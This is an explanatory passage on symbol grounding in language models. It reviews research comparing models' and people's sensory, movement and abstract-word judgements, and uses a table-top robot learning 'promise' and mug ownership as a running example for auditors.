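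Language models have absorbed much of this from text. According to Qiu (2025), human-like conceptual structure can emerge from predicting language alone, and it matches people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints inherent in human language at large scale may explain some of the coherence of the models' answers. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded.

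Floridi and colleagues state a condition for when this is safe. In any situation *h*, what a reader takes from the model's answer should be among the things a well-informed person could conclude from reliable sources:

conclusions from the model(*h*) ⊆ conclusions from human sources(*h*)

An answer that meets this condition can still be false if the sources are. Human texts are about the best standard for general questions about what owners may do, but they are no use for determining who owns the mug on this table unless someone has written it down.

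Contact with other speakers does not automatically change how an agent perceives things. In one of Vera's experiments, several agents learned the invented words from different images and then received feedback about the labels most of them had chosen. With feedback, they agreed unanimously on 98% of images, compared with 93% without it. But their stored averages for each word hardly moved closer together, and in a version with adjustable representations, random feedback brought them closer than real feedback did. The agents shared one visual network and had little left to disagree about, so the results are better evidence about that set-up than about human communities.

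### How far are people's own abstract concepts embodied?

Cognitive scientists disagree about whether human abstract concepts rest on the senses. If they do, an agent without a body may be missing part of their meaning. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes the traditional view that concepts are *amodal* symbols, which belong to none of the senses and resemble words in a "language of thought". Supporters of grounded cognition hold that concepts get their meaning from the senses, the body and the surroundings.

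One proposal for abstract words relies on metaphor. Amin and Rayz give the example "similarity is proximity", which connects an abstract relation to one that people can see, as when two opinions are called "close" or "far apart". Another proposal draws on emotions and bodily sensations. *The Grounding Gap* reviews research in which people asked about abstract words named many sensory, emotional and social experiences. They relied more on sensations inside the body for emotion words than for other abstract words.

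Critics of embodied theories reply that the body may cause people to acquire a concept without being part of the concept (Dove 2021, *Embodied Cognition*, an encyclopedia article revised in November 2026). People who are blind from birth answer many questions about colours much as sighted people do, presumably because they have learned the answers from language or other senses. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi 2025) describes a middle position, in which both sensory and linguistic experience contribute to concepts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the question as open and suggests comparing models trained only on text with people or with grounded models.

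Xu and colleagues made such a comparison, using four language models and ratings from more than 4,000 people. Typical questions were how exciting a "flower" is and how much one experiences it by smelling or by moving the torso. For each model and type of rating, they checked whether the model's ratings were less similar to individual people's ratings than people's ratings were to one another's.

| Type of rating | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than another person |
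|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement, such as excitement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had learned from images as well as text. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), compared the two models in more detail. For how strongly people experience things by sight, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4. For how easily a word brings an image to mind, it rose from 0.26 to 0.91, and for movements of the foot or leg only from 0.38 to 0.58. In general, the more closely a type of rating was related to vision, the more the correlation rose.

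This pattern suggests that the images helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways its developer did not disclose. Abstract words remained harder even with images. GPT-4's typical correlation with people was 0.56 for the more abstract half of the words and 0.65 for the more concrete half.

A model can also learn to give human-like ratings without any new sensory data. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. In a test on 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's and people's judgements of which words are alike rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses raised it from 0.19 to 0.58 and even improved the model's ratings of movement. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less. These results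 show that a model can learn which experiences people associate with a word, but not that it could recognise those experiences in sensor data. A correct rating of how visual "red" is, for example, would not help the robot find the mug.

*The Grounding Gap* examined how language models describe abstract nouns when they aren't asked about particular senses or feelings. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into sensory experience and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. They then compared how often models and people used each category for each noun.

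| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing whatever comes to mind | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Rating words on stated qualities, such as emotion | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The two tasks used different sets of words, but the contrast remained for the 93 words in both sets. So the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when answering freely.

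Missing senses are only one possible reason for this. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants were somewhat closer to people, so assistant training seems to account for part of the gap. It is also unclear how much the gap matters for an audit. A person who thinks of a courtroom on hearing "justice" and a model that lists "fairness" and "law" may still agree about which verdicts are just.

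### What is still missing for "promise"

Suppose a designer tries to teach the table-top robot the word "promise" using the methods described so far. A definition might be "to tell someone that you will certainly do something". The robot could learn from its sensors who is speaking and to whom, and could learn to predict whether the speaker will act. But the definition leaves out that the speaker is now obliged to act. A dictionary explains "oblige" with words such as "duty" and "must", which are defined in terms of one another, and neither sensing nor prediction gives the robot the meaning of any of them. Text does provide the rules that a speaker who has promised to do something should do it, and that the hearer can release the speaker from the promise. An auditor can test each of these rules with examples.

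The robot still has to decide which of the sentences it hears in the kitchen are promises. To do this, it must connect rules learned from text with a particular event, and notice whether the speaker was joking or the hearer declined the offer. None of these studies tests that connection. The dictionary networks have no sensors, Jetchev and colleagues' robot has no concept of obligation, and the rating experiments present words without situations. Grammatical words are also a problem, because the rules for "promise" depend on "if" and "not", which have no appearance and which the dictionary studies leave out.

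Some of what fixes the meaning also lies outside any agent. If the robot's record lists Ana as the owner of a mug that Ben has bought, the record is wrong because of the sale, not because of anything in the robot. Likewise, whether the robot makes a promise by saying "I promise to wash the mug" depends partly on whether people hold it to its word. An auditor who had read the robot's entire memory would still need to ask people who owns the mug and whether they hold the robot to its word.
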